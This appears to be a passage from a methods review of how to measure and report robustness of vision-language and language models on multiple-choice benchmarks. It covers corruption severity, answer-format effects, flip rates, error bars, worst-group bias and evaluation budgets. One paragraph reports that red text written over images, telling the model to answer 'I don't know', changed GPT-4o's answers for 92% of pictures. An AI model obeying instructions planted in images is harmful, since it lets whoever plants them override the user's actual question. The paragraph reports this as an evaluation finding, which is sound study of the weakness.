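Saxena and colleagues counted a violation whenever a model's accuracy dropped more at one severity level of a corruption than at the next higher one. They found violations in 30% of model-corruption combinations on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. If severity had no effect, the three drops would fall in random order and about five in six combinations would show a violation, so severity still matters on both benchmarks. Many violations also involve corruptions that barely reduce accuracy. The Qwen models lost 0.2 to 0.3 points to JPEG compression at every level, and differences that small are well within sampling error.

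Severity is a reasonable guide to the size of the drop on average, with mean RCE on MMBench rising from 1.6% at low severity to 4.0% at medium and 9.7% at high. Only 2 of the 378 low-severity results had a drop above 10 points, and both came from glass blur. Severity levels are much less reliable for comparing corruption types, since the strongest JPEG compression lowers the score by less than a point and the strongest upsampling lowers it by about 30.

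The seven on-or-off changes had a higher mean RCE on MMBench (11.5%) than the high-severity settings. Turning the picture upside down lowered the score by 10.3 points, inverting its colors by 10.1, and mirroring it by 6.9. Some of this loss may not reflect fragility, because these changes can alter the right answer. Mirroring swaps left and right, and inverting the colors changes the answer to "What color is the car?" A model that reads the altered picture correctly then loses a point. An evaluator could remove such questions.

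A score can also have the severity assumption built into its formula. In *BRUCE*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) cropped pictures progressively from each side and scored models with an index that averages five terms. Four describe the model's behavior, such as its loss of accuracy, and the fifth is the severity of the crop, so a model whose answers never changed would still score worse on a heavier crop. The severity term is the same for every model, so it can't change their ranking, but it makes the index hard to interpret as a measure of damage. They report that removing it left the results nearly the same, with a correlation of about 0.95.

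Their other index averages the loss of accuracy, the change in calibration, the loss of variety in the model's answers and a weighted count of failures. For models that don't report confidence, it leaves out the calibration term and averages the other three. Two models that give identical answers can therefore have different scores if only one of them reports confidence.

### Changing the prompt format

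The way a prompt lays out the options should not affect the answer either. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored Flaws in Multiple-Choice VQA Evaluations*, varied three details of multiple-choice questions about pictures:

- the labels (A, a, 1 or I)
- the mark next to the label (a colon, a dot, one bracket or two)
- the separator between options (a line break, a comma or a semicolon)

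This gives 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 formats. They tested seven small open models on five benchmarks, using every rotation of the answer options in each format so that a model's preference for a position wouldn't distort the comparison.

On A-OKVQA, a set of general-knowledge questions about pictures, LLaVA-OV (LLaVA-OneVision) ranked second-lowest, with 42.4% accuracy, in the benchmark's own format, which uses labels such as "(a)" and line breaks. It ranked first, with 89.9%, in a format that uses labels such as "A." and commas.

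Most of this jump comes from how the test scored the answers. Rosenthal and colleagues accepted only an exact match with the label, so "A." or "A)" counted as wrong. They also limited the output to the number of tokens a label needs, so a model that began its answer with a bracket could be cut off before reaching the letter. In the first format, only 47.5% of LLaVA-OV's outputs were valid labels. Of those, about 89% (42.4 / 47.5) were right, almost the same as in the second format.

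Rosenthal and colleagues call this share of valid outputs "coverage". When they left out results with coverage below 75%, the most extreme differences between formats disappeared, but some large ones remained. With line breaks and dots, LLaVA-OV scored 91.1% with capital letters and 59.9% with Roman numerals, although over 99% of its outputs were valid in both cases. Format had little effect on other models. Across all 48 formats on A-OKVQA, Gemma-3's accuracy stayed between 77.1% and 78.7% and Qwen-2.5-VL's between 85.1% and 88.2%.

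Formats with invalid outputs pull down a model's average over all 48 formats. Phi-3.5 scored zero on A-OKVQA in all 12 formats with numbered options, because none of its outputs was a valid label. Its average is 59.3% over the 48 formats but 79.0% over the other 36, which would put it ahead of Gemma-3 instead of 19 points behind. In a statistical model of all the results, numbered labels score an average of 10 points lower than lowercase letters. That average combines two models that never produced a valid numbered label with five that could use numbers, so it describes neither group well.

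The choice of reference also affects how well existing corrections seem to work. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that none of them solves the format problem, since none reproduced more than three of the seven models' ranks in the average over 48 formats. PriDe, a correction from the paper that introduced RStd, divides the probability of each label by an estimate of how much the model favors that label, and picks the label with the highest result. On A-OKVQA's own format, this raised LLaVA-OV from 42.4% to 91.4% and LLaVA-1.5 from 12.3% to 77.1%. PriDe's ranking also correlated at 0.86 with the reference ranking, compared with 0.32 for the uncorrected scores. It matched only two ranks exactly, but the reference includes the formats in which models scored zero for invalid outputs. Reading the label probabilities seems to work much better than exact matching of outputs for comparing what models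 know. Invalid outputs are still real failures for a product that needs a valid label, and an evaluator should report coverage next to accuracy for each format.

### Comparing sensitivity across datasets

Drops on different benchmarks are hard to compare because guessing earns more on some than on others. Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *PARC*, rescale every score s by the score r that random guessing would get:

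calibrated score = (s − r) / (1 − r) if s is at least r, and (s − r) / r if s is below r

The score is 1 for a perfect model, 0 for guessing and −1 for the worst possible performance. An accuracy of 70% becomes a score of 0.4 on two-option questions and 0.6 on four-option ones.

The rescaling matters most when a change to the prompt also changes the number of right answers. Suppose each question has three options and one right answer, and its negated version ("Which object is not red?") has two right answers. A model that scores 80% on both versions has a calibrated accuracy of 0.70 on the original and 0.40 on the negated version. Schmalfuss and colleagues found that models on MMBench scored higher on negated questions before calibration but lower after it. On a dataset with two options per question, where negation doesn't change the chance level, models did worse on negated questions before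 and after calibration.

The evaluation applied 11 changes to seven datasets and tested 22 models. Five of the changes, including negation, are meant to alter the right answer, so they test understanding and aren't perturbations. The other six reword the question or blur, brighten or rotate the picture. Averaged over the datasets, brightening was the most disruptive of the three picture changes, with a calibrated consistency of 0.63, against 0.67 for rotation and 0.79 for blur. But rotation was the most disruptive on three of the seven datasets, including MMBench (0.74, against 0.79 for brightening). Calibration makes the scores comparable, but the average still doesn't show which change matters on which dataset.

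PARC also combines accuracy with certainty, which is 1 if only one answer counts as likely for the model and 0 if all of them do. For questions with two options, the combined score is

reliability = (2 × accuracy − 1) × certainty

If a model's reliability is 0.4, its certainty and calibrated accuracy are both at least 0.4, but either could be the lower of the two. A model with 90% accuracy and a certainty of 0.5 scores 0.4, and so does a model with 70% accuracy and a certainty of 1. The second model is worse for a user who relies on the model's confidence to decide when to check an answer, because it is wrong more often and always confident.

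### Whether the worst setting matters

The worst-case drop and the mean drop both depend on which settings the evaluator included. Leaving out the three upsampling settings would lower Qwen3-VL-30B's worst drop on MMBench from 29.4 points to 23.2 and its mean drop from about 1.7 points to 1.4, a change of about a fifth in each. The mean also depends on how many mild changes the benchmark contains. In VLM-RobustBench, 30 of the 133 settings alter only color or brightness, and a benchmark with fewer of these would probably produce a larger mean drop for the same model.

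The worst setting may also never occur in use. Sixfold upsampling, for example, matters little to a product that gives the model photographs at their original size, though it does matter to one that enlarges thumbnails or small crops first.

A model's preprocessing also affects the result. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) found this in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, where they made 27 light changes to each picture. Shrinking a picture to 90% of its size changed 8% to 9% of answers from two Qwen2.5-VL models, but only 2% from LLaVA, Phi-3.5 and InternVL models. LLaVA-1.5 resizes every picture to 336 by 336 pixels, which probably undoes most of the change. When they shrank the picture and then padded it back to its original size, so that resizing could no longer undo the change, the LLaVA, Phi-3.5 and InternVL models changed 5% to 6% of their answers.

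Fixed resizing may be a disadvantage for other corruptions. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* suggests that models such as Qwen2.5-VL, which process images at varying resolutions, may partly compensate for blur, while fixed-resolution encoders lose fine detail more easily. The ranking of models by their worst setting could therefore depend on the type of corruption, even when the models have similar accuracy on clean images.

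One unusual setting can also dominate a score that counts any change in the answer. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' test of 560 pictures, at least one edit to the picture changed GPT-4o's answer for 93% of pictures, against 49% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Red text written over the picture, such as an instruction to answer "I don't know", changed GPT-4o's answer for 92% by itself. Each of the other types of edit, such as shifting or rotating, changed it for 8% to 19%, about the same as for Gemini. The 93% is relevant to anyone worried about instructions hidden in pictures, but misleading for someone whose pictures are only a little off-center.

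These objections apply to ranking models by their worst setting. A list of the settings in which each model fails is useful without a ranking, because readers can ignore the settings that don't apply to them. Someone choosing a model for photographs taken in poor light could look up strong shot noise (the grain in such photographs), which lowers the Gemma model's MMBench score by 12.9 points, the InternVL models' by 12.4, Molmo's by 5.6 and Qwen's by 5.1. They couldn't get this information from the mean over 133 settings or from the worst-case drop, which comes from upsampling for all these models.

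A list can also show which weaknesses all the models share and which ones a different model could avoid. Strong upsampling and elastic distortion sharply lower every model's score on MMBench, so switching models won't help a product that produces such pictures, but changing its image processing might. The list covers only tested settings, and a cutoff can leave out important ones. With a cutoff of 10 points, it would omit mild glass blur for seven of the nine models that answered without reasoning, although the blur lowers their scores by 5.6 to 9.5 points. Reporting the size of the drop for every setting avoids the need for a cutoff.

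## How well averages predict finer scores, and how noisy finer scores are

A list of the drops for all 133 corruption settings gives more detail than their mean, but each drop is less certain than the mean, and the largest may be partly due to chance. Averages also predict at least one finer score, the flip rate, fairly well.

### The case for the average

Average accuracy estimates how often a user will get a right answer. If a product's questions have the same mix as the benchmark's, a model with 90% average accuracy will answer about nine in ten correctly, whether its errors are spread evenly or fall in one class. If all errors are equally bad, a user who wants the fewest errors needs only this average. If the mix differs, the evaluator can weight the classes to match the product's mix and use the weighted average.

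The average also varies least from sample to sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger set of possible questions. For answers that are right or wrong, the standard error (the typical distance between the measured and the true accuracy) is

SE = √[p(1 − p) / n]

where p is the accuracy and n the number of questions. The MMLU sample that Hanna and Feng used has 1,140 questions, 20 from each of 57 subjects. If a model's true accuracy is 80% in every subject, the standard error is 1.2 points for the overall score and 8.9 points for a single subject.

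This precision makes averages good for ranking models. Suppose a second model's true accuracy is 85% in every subject, and the two models' errors are independent. The better model would have the higher overall score about 99.9% of the time, but the weaker one would score higher in about 15 of the 57 subjects. A reader of the subject scores might conclude that each model has its own strengths.

### Predicting the flip rate from cheaper scores

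If averages predicted the finer scores, evaluators could often skip the finer ones. Goliakova and colleagues tested this for the flip rate. They ran ten models with fewer than 10 billion parameters on 17 tasks, including 12 MMLU subjects, and presented every question with its options in every possible order. This gave a full flip rate for each of the 170 pairs of model and task. They then computed other scores from only a few orders and measured how well each one predicted the full flip rate, using R², the share of the variation in flip rates that a score accounts for.

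Among scores that use only the original order, the best predictor was the average probability the model assigned to the correct answer, with an R² of about 0.89. The table gives R² for scores that use more orders.

| Score | Original and reversed order | Two random orders | All rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.873 | 0.881 | 0.877 |
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.893 | 0.894 | 0.894 |
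| Worst accuracy | 0.870 | 0.831 | 0.923 |
| Flip rate over the tested orders | 0.829 | 0.479 | 0.953 |

Average accuracy predicts the flip rate well. When an evaluator could test only two orders, average accuracy was also more reliable than the flip rate, because a flip rate from two random orders predicted the full flip rate poorly. Goliakova and colleagues found that the probability-based scores hardly changed with the choice of orders, because increases on some questions offset decreases on others. This offsetting probably explains why extra orders didn't improve their predictions.

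Part of the relationship is arithmetic, since high accuracy limits how many questions can flip. Pooling easy and hard tasks also widens the range of flip rates, which raises R². Similar models compared on one task have a narrower range of flip rates, so the same prediction errors matter more. If the 170 flip rates had a standard deviation of 20 points, an R² of 0.877 would leave a typical error of about 7 points.

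Average accuracy can also fail to predict consistency when something other than the model's ability changes. For example, two-stage prompting lowered GPT-4.1 mini's flip rate but left its accuracy almost the same.

Even a perfect prediction of the flip rate wouldn't show which class or answer position fails. Goliakova and colleagues also tested only small models, varied only the option order, and read answers only from next-token probabilities. FACET-PROBE showed that leading models flip much less. For some of them most flips are noise, so the relationship may be weaker for leading models.

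### Paired comparisons and a one-point threshold

Robustness tests have a statistical advantage over most comparisons, because the model answers the same questions before and after the perturbation. Miller recommends working out the difference on each question and computing the standard error from those differences. A question that is hard in both conditions then adds nothing to the error. For right-or-wrong answers, the difference on each question is 1 for a gain, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise, so the standard error of the change in accuracy is

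SE = √{[gains + losses − (gains − losses)²] / n}

with gains and losses as shares of the questions.

VLM-RobustBench shows how much pairing helps. Saxena and colleagues call a corruption setting benign if it lowers accuracy by at most 1 point, and they report that 64% to 90% of the 42 mildest settings are benign on MMBench, depending on the model. Each accuracy is measured on 869 questions, so a 1-point drop is fewer than nine questions.

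If they had used different questions for the clean and corrupted tests, the standard error of a drop would be about 1.5 points at their models' average accuracy of 88%, and the threshold would mean very little. They used the same questions for both, so the standard error depends on how many answers change. At the mildest severity, an average of 1.79% of answers changed from right to wrong and 1.05% from wrong to right, which gives a standard error of 0.57 points.

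Even with pairing, noise can put a setting on the wrong side of the 1-point threshold. The 95% interval around a measured drop of 1 point runs from about −0.1 to 2.1 points, and a setting whose true drop is 1 point is equally likely to measure above or below the threshold. The labels are more reliable for settings that change few answers. Automatic contrast adjustment, for example, changed 0.2% of answers in each direction, which gives a standard error of about 0.2 points.

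All 42 drops for a model are also measured from the same clean score. If that score is half a point too high by chance, every drop is half a point too large, and several settings can cross the threshold together. The share of benign settings is therefore less certain than it would be with 42 independent measurements.

Saxena and colleagues argue that sampling variance doesn't affect their results, because they fixed the random seeds and the outputs are deterministic. A rerun on the same 869 questions should therefore give the same answers, but the drops could differ on another 869 questions, and they themselves say that gains below half a point may be noise.

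Pairing helps less in comparisons between two models, since different models get different questions wrong. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. Pairing lowered the standard error of the difference between two models from about 1.6 points to 1.3. By Miller's formula, this implies a correlation of about 0.4 between two models' results, compared with about 0.86 between the clean and mildly corrupted results in VLM-RobustBench.

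### Related questions and resampling

The formulas above assume that questions are independent. Some benchmarks ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error, which includes the correlation between questions on the same passage. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times as large as the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger.

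Versions of one question in a robustness test form a cluster too. If an evaluator asks 1,000 questions with the answer options in six different orders, the 6,000 answers carry much less information than answers to 6,000 separate questions would. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by resampling whole questions, with all their paraphrases, rather than single paraphrases. It also cites a 2026 finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

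In a bootstrap, the evaluator draws a new set of questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, recomputes the score, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the resulting scores gives the 95% confidence interval. Miller considers this unnecessary for a simple average, whose interval can be calculated with a formula, but it is useful for scores without a convenient formula. Hanna and Feng used a bootstrap for the flip rate and RStd, and an exact formula for accuracy.

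Few evaluations report any of these. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for paired and clustered comparisons, notes that the field has largely reported scores without error bars, even though the library's methods are all decades old.

### The lowest of many scores

The lowest of many finer scores also tends to understate the model's true accuracy. Suppose again that this accuracy is 80% in all 57 subjects, with 20 questions each. By chance alone, the lowest subject score will average about 58% and the highest about 97%, a gap of about 40 points between subjects on which the model is equally accurate.

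The lowest score tends to be too low because the model was probably unlucky on that group as well as weak. This bias grows with the number of groups and shrinks with the number of questions in each. If every MMLU subject had 100 questions, as the full Global Facts subject does, the lowest score would still be only about 70%. Bringing it within 5 points of the true value would take about 350 questions per subject, or about 20,000 in total, more than MMLU's roughly 14,000.

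Testing each subject for weakness doesn't solve this, because of the multiple-comparisons problem. At the usual 5% level, a one-sided test against 80% accuracy flags any subject with 12 or fewer right answers out of 20. The chance of a false alarm is 3.2% in each subject, but the chance of at least one across all 57 is 84%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. Only subjects with 9 or fewer correct answers would then count as weak, and the chance of any false alarm would fall to about 3%. But the corrected test would miss most real weaknesses of moderate size. For example, it would flag a subject with a true accuracy of 50% only 41% of the time.

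The same problem affects rankings. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models and compared every pair. The six uncorrected tests produced at least one false difference in 19% of the simulations, and the Bonferroni correction reduced this to 4%. Among the six real models, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and 3 after it.

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, flag weak groups under a rule that limits the expected share of flags that are false, which is milder than limiting the chance of any false flag. They apply it to COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Among 58 groups defined by race, gender and age, they flagged those with a false positive rate at least 5 points above average, while holding the expected share of false flags to 10%. They reason that wrongly flagging a group does less harm than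 wrongly certifying that a model treats it fairly.

Scores that measure the spread across groups are biased as well. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that common measures, including the gap between the best and worst groups and the variance, overstate the true differences. For the variance, the size of the bias is exact:

expected variance of the measured scores = variance of the true scores + average squared standard error

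In the example of 57 subjects, the true variance is zero and the squared standard error is 8.9², or about 80. The measured scores would have a standard deviation of about 9 points even though the subjects don't differ. An RStd has the same bias.

An ordinary bootstrap makes this bias worse. It treats the measured scores as the true scores and adds a second round of sampling noise, so the average variance in the resamples would be about 156 instead of 80. The interval would centre on a standard deviation of about 12 points, when the true value is zero. Lum and colleagues propose an estimator that subtracts both rounds of noise. On census income data, the usual measures showed significant differences between demographic groups, but the corrected one didn't.

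Hanna and Feng's intervals for RStd are ordinary bootstrap intervals, so they are probably too high for models with an RStd close to zero, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.42. Llama's fall of 4.75 points is too large for this bias to explain.

A worst-case drop is the maximum of many noisy numbers, so it tends to be too large, whereas a minimum tends to be too small. In VLM-RobustBench, this bias matters little on MMBench, where sixfold upsampling is the worst setting for every model, usually by a wide margin. It matters more on MMMU-Pro. Molmo2-4B's worst drop there is 5.6 points, but four other settings produce drops of 4.0 to 4.6 points, so which setting ranks worst is partly due to chance.

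### Better estimates for small groups

The simplest way to reduce this noise is to make the groups larger. Merging the 57 subjects into four areas of 285 questions would cut the standard error from 8.9 points to 2.4. Sampling noise alone would then put the lowest area at about 78%, compared with 58% for the lowest subject. But a merged area can hide a weak subject.

When no more questions exist, an evaluator can get more information from each one. In an example from Miller, question difficulty varies evenly from impossible to trivial. Compared with one answer per question, averaging two lowers the variance of the score by a third, and averaging four lowers it by half. Using the model's probability for the correct answer lowers it by two-thirds, and no number of repeated answers can lower it further. The remaining variance comes from the choice of questions. Setting the temperature to 0 is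 not a substitute because, although it removes the randomness in the answers, it triples the variance between questions in a similar true-or-false example, where each probability becomes 0 or 1.

Splitting the questions in half, as Zhang and colleagues split their models' answers, removes the bias of picking the lowest score, because the worst subject is chosen on one half and scored on the other. In the example, the subject that did worst in the first half would score 80% on average in the second, which is its true accuracy. This estimate is less precise, since a score on ten questions has a standard error of 12.6 points. The subject that does worst in the first half may also not be the one with the lowest true accuracy, so when subjects really differ, this method tends to make the worst one look better than it is.

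The evaluator can correct the measured variance between groups by subtracting the average squared standard error and replacing a negative result with zero. According to slides in *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023), this correction goes back to Cochran's 1954 work.

The estimated spread is also what a hierarchical model needs. Such a model assumes that the groups resemble one another to some degree, and pulls each group's score towards what the other groups would predict. Noisy scores move the most. Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, use this formula:

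estimate = [A × own score + σ² × predicted score] / (A + σ²)

Here σ is the standard error of the group's own score, and A is the variance of the true scores around the predictions. The predictions come from a regression on features such as the topic and the model's confidence. Fogliato and colleagues fit the regression on half the data and apply it to the other half, so that chance error in a group's score doesn't affect its prediction.

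Suppose a model scores 58% on a subject with 20 questions, and the prediction is its overall mean of 80%. If true subject scores vary around that mean with a standard deviation of 10 points, their variance A is 100. The sampling variance σ² is about 80, so the estimate of the subject's true score is 68%. With 100 questions, σ² would be about 16 and the estimate 61%. If true scores didn't differ between subjects, A would be zero and every subject's estimate would be 80%.

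Fogliato and colleagues tested the method on four small language models and several multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU. They drew small samples 1,000 times and compared the estimates with the scores on the full data. The squared error was about 30% lower on average than for plain group averages, which would need about 43% more questions to achieve the same improvement. The 95% intervals were about 20% narrower, although some contained the true score only about 90% of the time. However, the method had a higher error than plain averages on the text-generation tasks of BIG-bench, a large collection with mostly large groups.

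The method's weakness for robustness testing is that it also pulls truly low scores towards the mean. A subject with a measured and true accuracy of 40% would get an estimate of 58% in the example above. The method lowers the average error over all groups, but its estimate may be furthest off for the worst group. It is still attractive when many groups are tiny, as happens when evaluators define groups by several features at once. In the diabetes data that *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) uses as an example, almost half of the groups have fewer than 25 members.

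Another approach is to report a range for the worst group. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) computes an optimistic and a pessimistic accuracy for each group, 1.64 standard errors above and below the measured one, and takes the lowest of each across groups. If the lowest subject scored 58%, these would be about 76% and 40%. Even the optimistic figure is below the true 80%, because the bounds don't correct for picking the lowest of 57 scores.

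Cherian and Candès compute bounds that hold for all groups at once, including the one that looks worst. They resample the whole dataset many times and record the largest error in any group each time, after scaling the errors so that the smallest groups don't dominate. The 95th percentile of these largest errors sets the margin for every group. In one test, they used 4,000 data points to check a method meant to capture the right value 90% of the time. The inputs ran from 0 to 5, and they checked 1,275 overlapping ranges. They could say with 95% confidence that the method captured the right value at least 80.2% of the time in every range of length 1.

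Such bounds are useful only when groups are large. For 57 subjects with 20 questions each, a margin that covered every subject at once would be nearly 30 points, so an evaluator could be confident only that a subject with a measured accuracy of 80% has a true accuracy above about 50%.

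## Choosing how finely to report robustness

Every finer score requires more calls to the model or has a wider margin of error, so an evaluator can report only a few well. Which ones to report depends on the decision the results will inform.

### Matching the scores to the decision

Average accuracy over balanced option orders is the best main score for ranking models, because it has the least noise and favors no answer position. The worst-case drop ranks models poorly, since one setting determined it for every model on MMBench. The flip rate can separate two models whose average accuracies are too close to distinguish, but it adds little when models differ widely in ability. Across the 18 models that Paruchuri and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between ability and flip rate was about −0.95.

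A release decision needs a limit, such as allowing no listed corruption to lower accuracy by more than 5 points. An average over corruptions can't show whether a model meets this limit, so the evaluator needs the drop for each corruption, and the whole confidence interval for each drop should lie below 5 points. If a release were blocked only when a drop was shown to exceed 5 points, a model would be more likely to pass on a smaller test, because fewer questions give wider intervals.

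An engineer diagnosing a fault needs the question-by-condition table itself, regrouped by correct letter, content class, segment and corruption. False alarms do little harm at this stage, because the engineer can test each suspected fault on new questions.

If a company knows the mix of inputs its product will receive, it can weight the scores to match. Suppose model X scores 90% on clear photographs, 84% on dim ones and 61% on enlarged thumbnails, and model Y scores 88%, 87% and 80%. The plain mean puts Y ahead by almost 7 points, but if 80% of the product's pictures are clear, 15% dim and 5% enlarged, the weighted scores differ by less than a quarter of a point. The company can do this calculation only if the evaluator reports each condition separately.

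### What researchers recommend

Four of the studies recommend specific scores to report alongside accuracy. The last column gives the number of model calls each design would need for 1,000 four-option questions.

| Study | Recommended scores | Measure of the noise floor | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Feng | Flip rate and RStd | Repeats on 100 questions | 4,000 |
| Paruchuri and colleagues | Flip rate over six orders | Six identical calls, for two models | 12,000 |
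| Zhang and colleagues | INS and WTD | Simulated from 20 calls without the added text | 40,000 |
| Saxena and colleagues | Worst-case drop and severe-failure rate | None | 135,000 |

The first figure leaves out the small repeat check, and the last includes the clean and no-picture baselines.

These scores can rank different models as most robust. Here are three invented models that each answer every question correctly on clean pictures and lose an average of 5 points over ten corruption settings. WTD covers the worst tenth of questions.

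| What the corruption does | Worst-case drop | Flip rate | INS | WTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One setting makes half of the answers wrong, and the others do no harm | 50 | 50% | 5 | 10 |
| Each setting makes a different 5% of answers wrong | 5 | 50% | 5 | 10 |
| Every setting makes the same 5% of answers wrong | 5 | 5% | 5 | 50 |

The model that always fails on the same questions has the lowest flip rate and the highest WTD. Only the worst-case drop identifies the model with one disastrous setting. The measures conflict because Saxena and colleagues look for the worst setting across all questions, while Zhang and colleagues look for the worst questions across all versions of the added text. The worst-case drop matters more to a developer who can avoid a bad setting, for instance by never enlarging thumbnails, while WTD matters more to a hospital that can't predict which patients' questions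 will go wrong.

The studies also order the options differently. Hanna and Feng rotate the options. Paruchuri and colleagues draw six orders at random, which covers orders that rotation never produces but does not place each option under each letter equally often. They found that three orders revealed most of the flips that six did. With four options, an evaluator can run the four rotations first and use random orders for any further calls.

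Saxena and colleagues recommend the worst-case drop and severe-failure rate for assessing deployment risk, and mean corruption error for ranking models. Their advice on deployment risk is sound if the tested settings resemble those in the product. Ranking by mean corruption error adds little, since it mostly reproduced the ranking on clean pictures.

### Official guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31. The guidance covers setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running tests, and analyzing and reporting results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) says evaluators should report confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims that go beyond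 what the benchmark tested.

The initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2, as quoted in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), suggests that evaluators "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". It also lists measuring worst-case behavior as an emerging practice for high-stakes assessments. The draft focuses on capability but notes that many of its practices also apply to robustness. The Princeton comment asks NIST to go further and recommend repeated runs, perturbation tests and reports of the worst outcomes. Its evidence comes from more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, in which accuracy rose steadily over successive releases while reliability improved only marginally. Those runs tested AI agents, so they don't show how much robustness on multiple-choice benchmarks has lagged behind accuracy.

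A second NIST publication from February 2026, AI 800-3, deals with the intervals. NIST points out that the same accuracy figure can describe either how well the model does on these particular test items or how well it would do on similar ones. An evaluator should therefore say which of the two a reported interval is for.

*Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), a guide published in July 2026 by government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, builds on the January draft. It recommends mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk, and it cautions against relying on summary statistics alone. It also advises evaluators to run several trials of each question and to work out beforehand how many questions they need. It doesn't set a minimum group size or number of trials, or specify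 what evaluators with small budgets should do first.

### A plan for 1,000 picture questions

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 four-option questions about pictures and wants to know whether a model can handle photographs taken on phones.

Before running the model, the evaluator writes down the perturbations, the content classes, the main scores and any limit the model must meet. The perturbations here are the four rotations of the answer options and five image distortions (dim light, motion blur, shot noise, JPEG compression and enlargement), each at two severities. The evaluator also removes questions whose right answer a perturbation would change, such as those with an "all of the above" option.

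The prompt and the method of extracting answers also need to be settled, using questions that won't count towards the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using 70% to 80% of a benchmark for this tuning, as a rule of thumb to start from. That would leave about 250 of the 1,000 questions, or 50 in each of five classes, and an accuracy near 85% would have a margin of error of about 10 points in each class. Tuning on questions from another benchmark would leave all 1,000 for the results.

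To measure the noise floor, or how often answers flip when the prompt stays the same, the evaluator sends each question with its clean picture in all four rotations of the answer options, then sends the original order three more times. The first call counts in both sets, so each set has four calls. The sets must be the same size because a flip rate rises with the number of calls. If answers flip on 12% of questions under rotation and 7% under repetition, about 5 points are due to order, with a margin of error of at most about 2.6 points.

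**Groups should have a minimum size.** With 100 questions in a class and an accuracy of 85%, the margin of error is 7 points. If the model were equally accurate on ten such classes, the lowest score would be about 5.5 points below the true accuracy by chance. With five classes of 200, it would be about 3 points below. Five classes are therefore a better choice for this benchmark, and the evaluator should merge any smaller classes before seeing the results.

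A robustness report should give a few main scores with intervals: average accuracy over the four rotations, the flip rate next to its noise floor, and the accuracy of the weakest class. The margin for the weakest class should be wide enough to cover all five classes at once. That margin is about 6.5 points with one answer per question, and somewhat narrower after averaging over the rotations.

The evaluator should also list the drop in accuracy for each picture setting. If a setting turns 5% of answers from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, the drop is 3 points. An interval that allows for ten comparisons runs from about 0.7 to 5.3. This model would not pass the release rule above, because its true drop could exceed 5 points. If the measured drop stayed the same, about 1,400 questions would bring the upper end of the interval down to 5.

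Reports should include a question-by-condition table. Each row should give the question's class and correct option, the option the model chose in each condition, and whether answer extraction failed. Readers can then compute RStd, the strict score or a weighted average without running the model again. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's AI safety institute argues more broadly that readers need enough detail to interpret results accurately.

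The plan needs 18 calls per question:

| Test | Calls per question | Total calls |
|---|---|---|
| Clean picture, four rotations | 4 | 4,000 |
| Clean picture, three repeats of the original order | 3 | 3,000 |
| Ten picture settings, original order | 10 | 10,000 |
| No picture | 1 | 1,000 |
| Total | 18 | 18,000 |

The calls without a picture show how many questions the model can answer from the text alone. The four identical clean calls give a steadier baseline for measuring the ten drops than a single call would.

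Saxena and colleagues' full sweep of 133 settings on 869 questions takes 115,577 calls per model, more than six times as many as the plan. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. A call with 1,500 input tokens and 500 output tokens would therefore cost 3.2 cents, which puts the plan at about $580 and the sweep at about $3,700. With 2,000 output tokens per call, the costs rise to about $1,660 and $10,600.

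The sweep can find weaknesses that nobody thought to test for. For example, a list drawn up for phone photographs would probably omit glass blur. But the sweep doesn't repeat calls and uses only one option order, so it can't measure the noise floor or the effect of option order.

A cheaper way to look for unexpected drops is to run all 133 settings on 200 of the questions, which adds 26,600 calls, or about $850. A sample of that size is usually enough to distinguish a 10-point drop from noise, even after correction for 133 comparisons. The evaluator can then retest the worst settings on the other 800 questions, so that chance low scores in the first sample don't inflate the reported drops.

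WTD takes too many calls to run on the whole benchmark, since Zhang and colleagues used 40 per question to test a single kind of perturbation. But they found that 88.3% of the total change in accuracy came from the 10% of questions whose accuracy rose most and the 10% whose accuracy fell most. An evaluator could therefore make extra calls only on questions whose answers changed in the main test. This would show which changes are real, but it would miss fragile questions whose answers happened not to change in that test.

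### What developers publish

Headline results for recent models usually give one accuracy per benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 is an example (a system card is the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and safety). Its changelog corrects the model's MMMU-Pro score from 70.7% to 70.6%. The benchmark would need about 200,000 questions for the standard error to be as small as that correction.

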